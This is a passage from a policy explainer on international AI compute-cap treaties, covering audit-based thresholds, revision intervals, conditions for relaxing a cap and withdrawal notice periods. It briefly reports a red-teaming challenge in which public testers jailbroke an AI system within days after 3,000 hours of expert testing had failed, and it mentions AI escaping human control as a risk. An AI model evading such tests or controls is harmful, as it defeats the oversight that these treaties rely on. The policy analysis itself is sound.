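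Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that depends less on the compute estimate. Developers could train above a compute threshold only if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. No existing network has that authority. Because the threshold would trigger audits instead of a ban, governments might find it easier to agree on a low one. In the treaty proposals from 2023 and 2024 that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at levels from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

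Governments would then have to agree on how to interpret the audits. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views of the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, suggests designing tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts build biological weapons. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. The choice between these approaches may matter more than the threshold, because if the audits are inconclusive, training continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

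### Revising and relaxing the cap

Proposals differ on how often to revise a threshold. Heim and Koessler would revise it as often as every couple of months, and Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty has governments meet at least once a year. MIRI's draft schedules a review conference every three years, though the technical body can propose changes in between. The table shows how far the onset would fall between revisions.

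| Interval | Example | Fall if the onset drops 3-fold a year (orders of magnitude) | Fall if it drops 10-fold a year (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Heim and Koessler | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | Miotti and Wasil | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 years | Review conference in MIRI's draft | 1.4 | 3 |
| 8 years | IPCC ranges of 2013 and 2021 | 3.8 | 8 |

The IPCC's pace would be too slow to be useful for a cap. A yearly revision seems workable if governments also agree on a default reduction in the cap for the months between revisions.

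Deciding when to relax a cap is a different problem, because a model above the danger bar could become safe to build. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after researchers had for years solved problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and governments had strong controls on misuse. Finke looked at earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. These treaties mainly set out how a single country can leave.

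Finke also explains that people could game such conditions. Companies would try to meet the wording whether or not the risk had fallen, and people who oppose relaxing the cap could provoke incidents to block it. Even if no incidents occur under a cap, that is weak evidence about the larger models that a higher cap would allow. Direct tests can also mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, during which no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

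Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The delay would give researchers time to learn which conditions make sense. But an extension also requires agreement, so a government that wants to end the cap could wait for the agreement to expire. MIRI's draft has no fixed end date, which favors the more cautious side.

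A government could also leave early. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data center so far. The notice period would give the remaining members time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. MIRI would require 12 months, during which the other members could make sure the departing country didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A short notice period might persuade more countries to join, but it would give the others less time to act if one left to race ahead.
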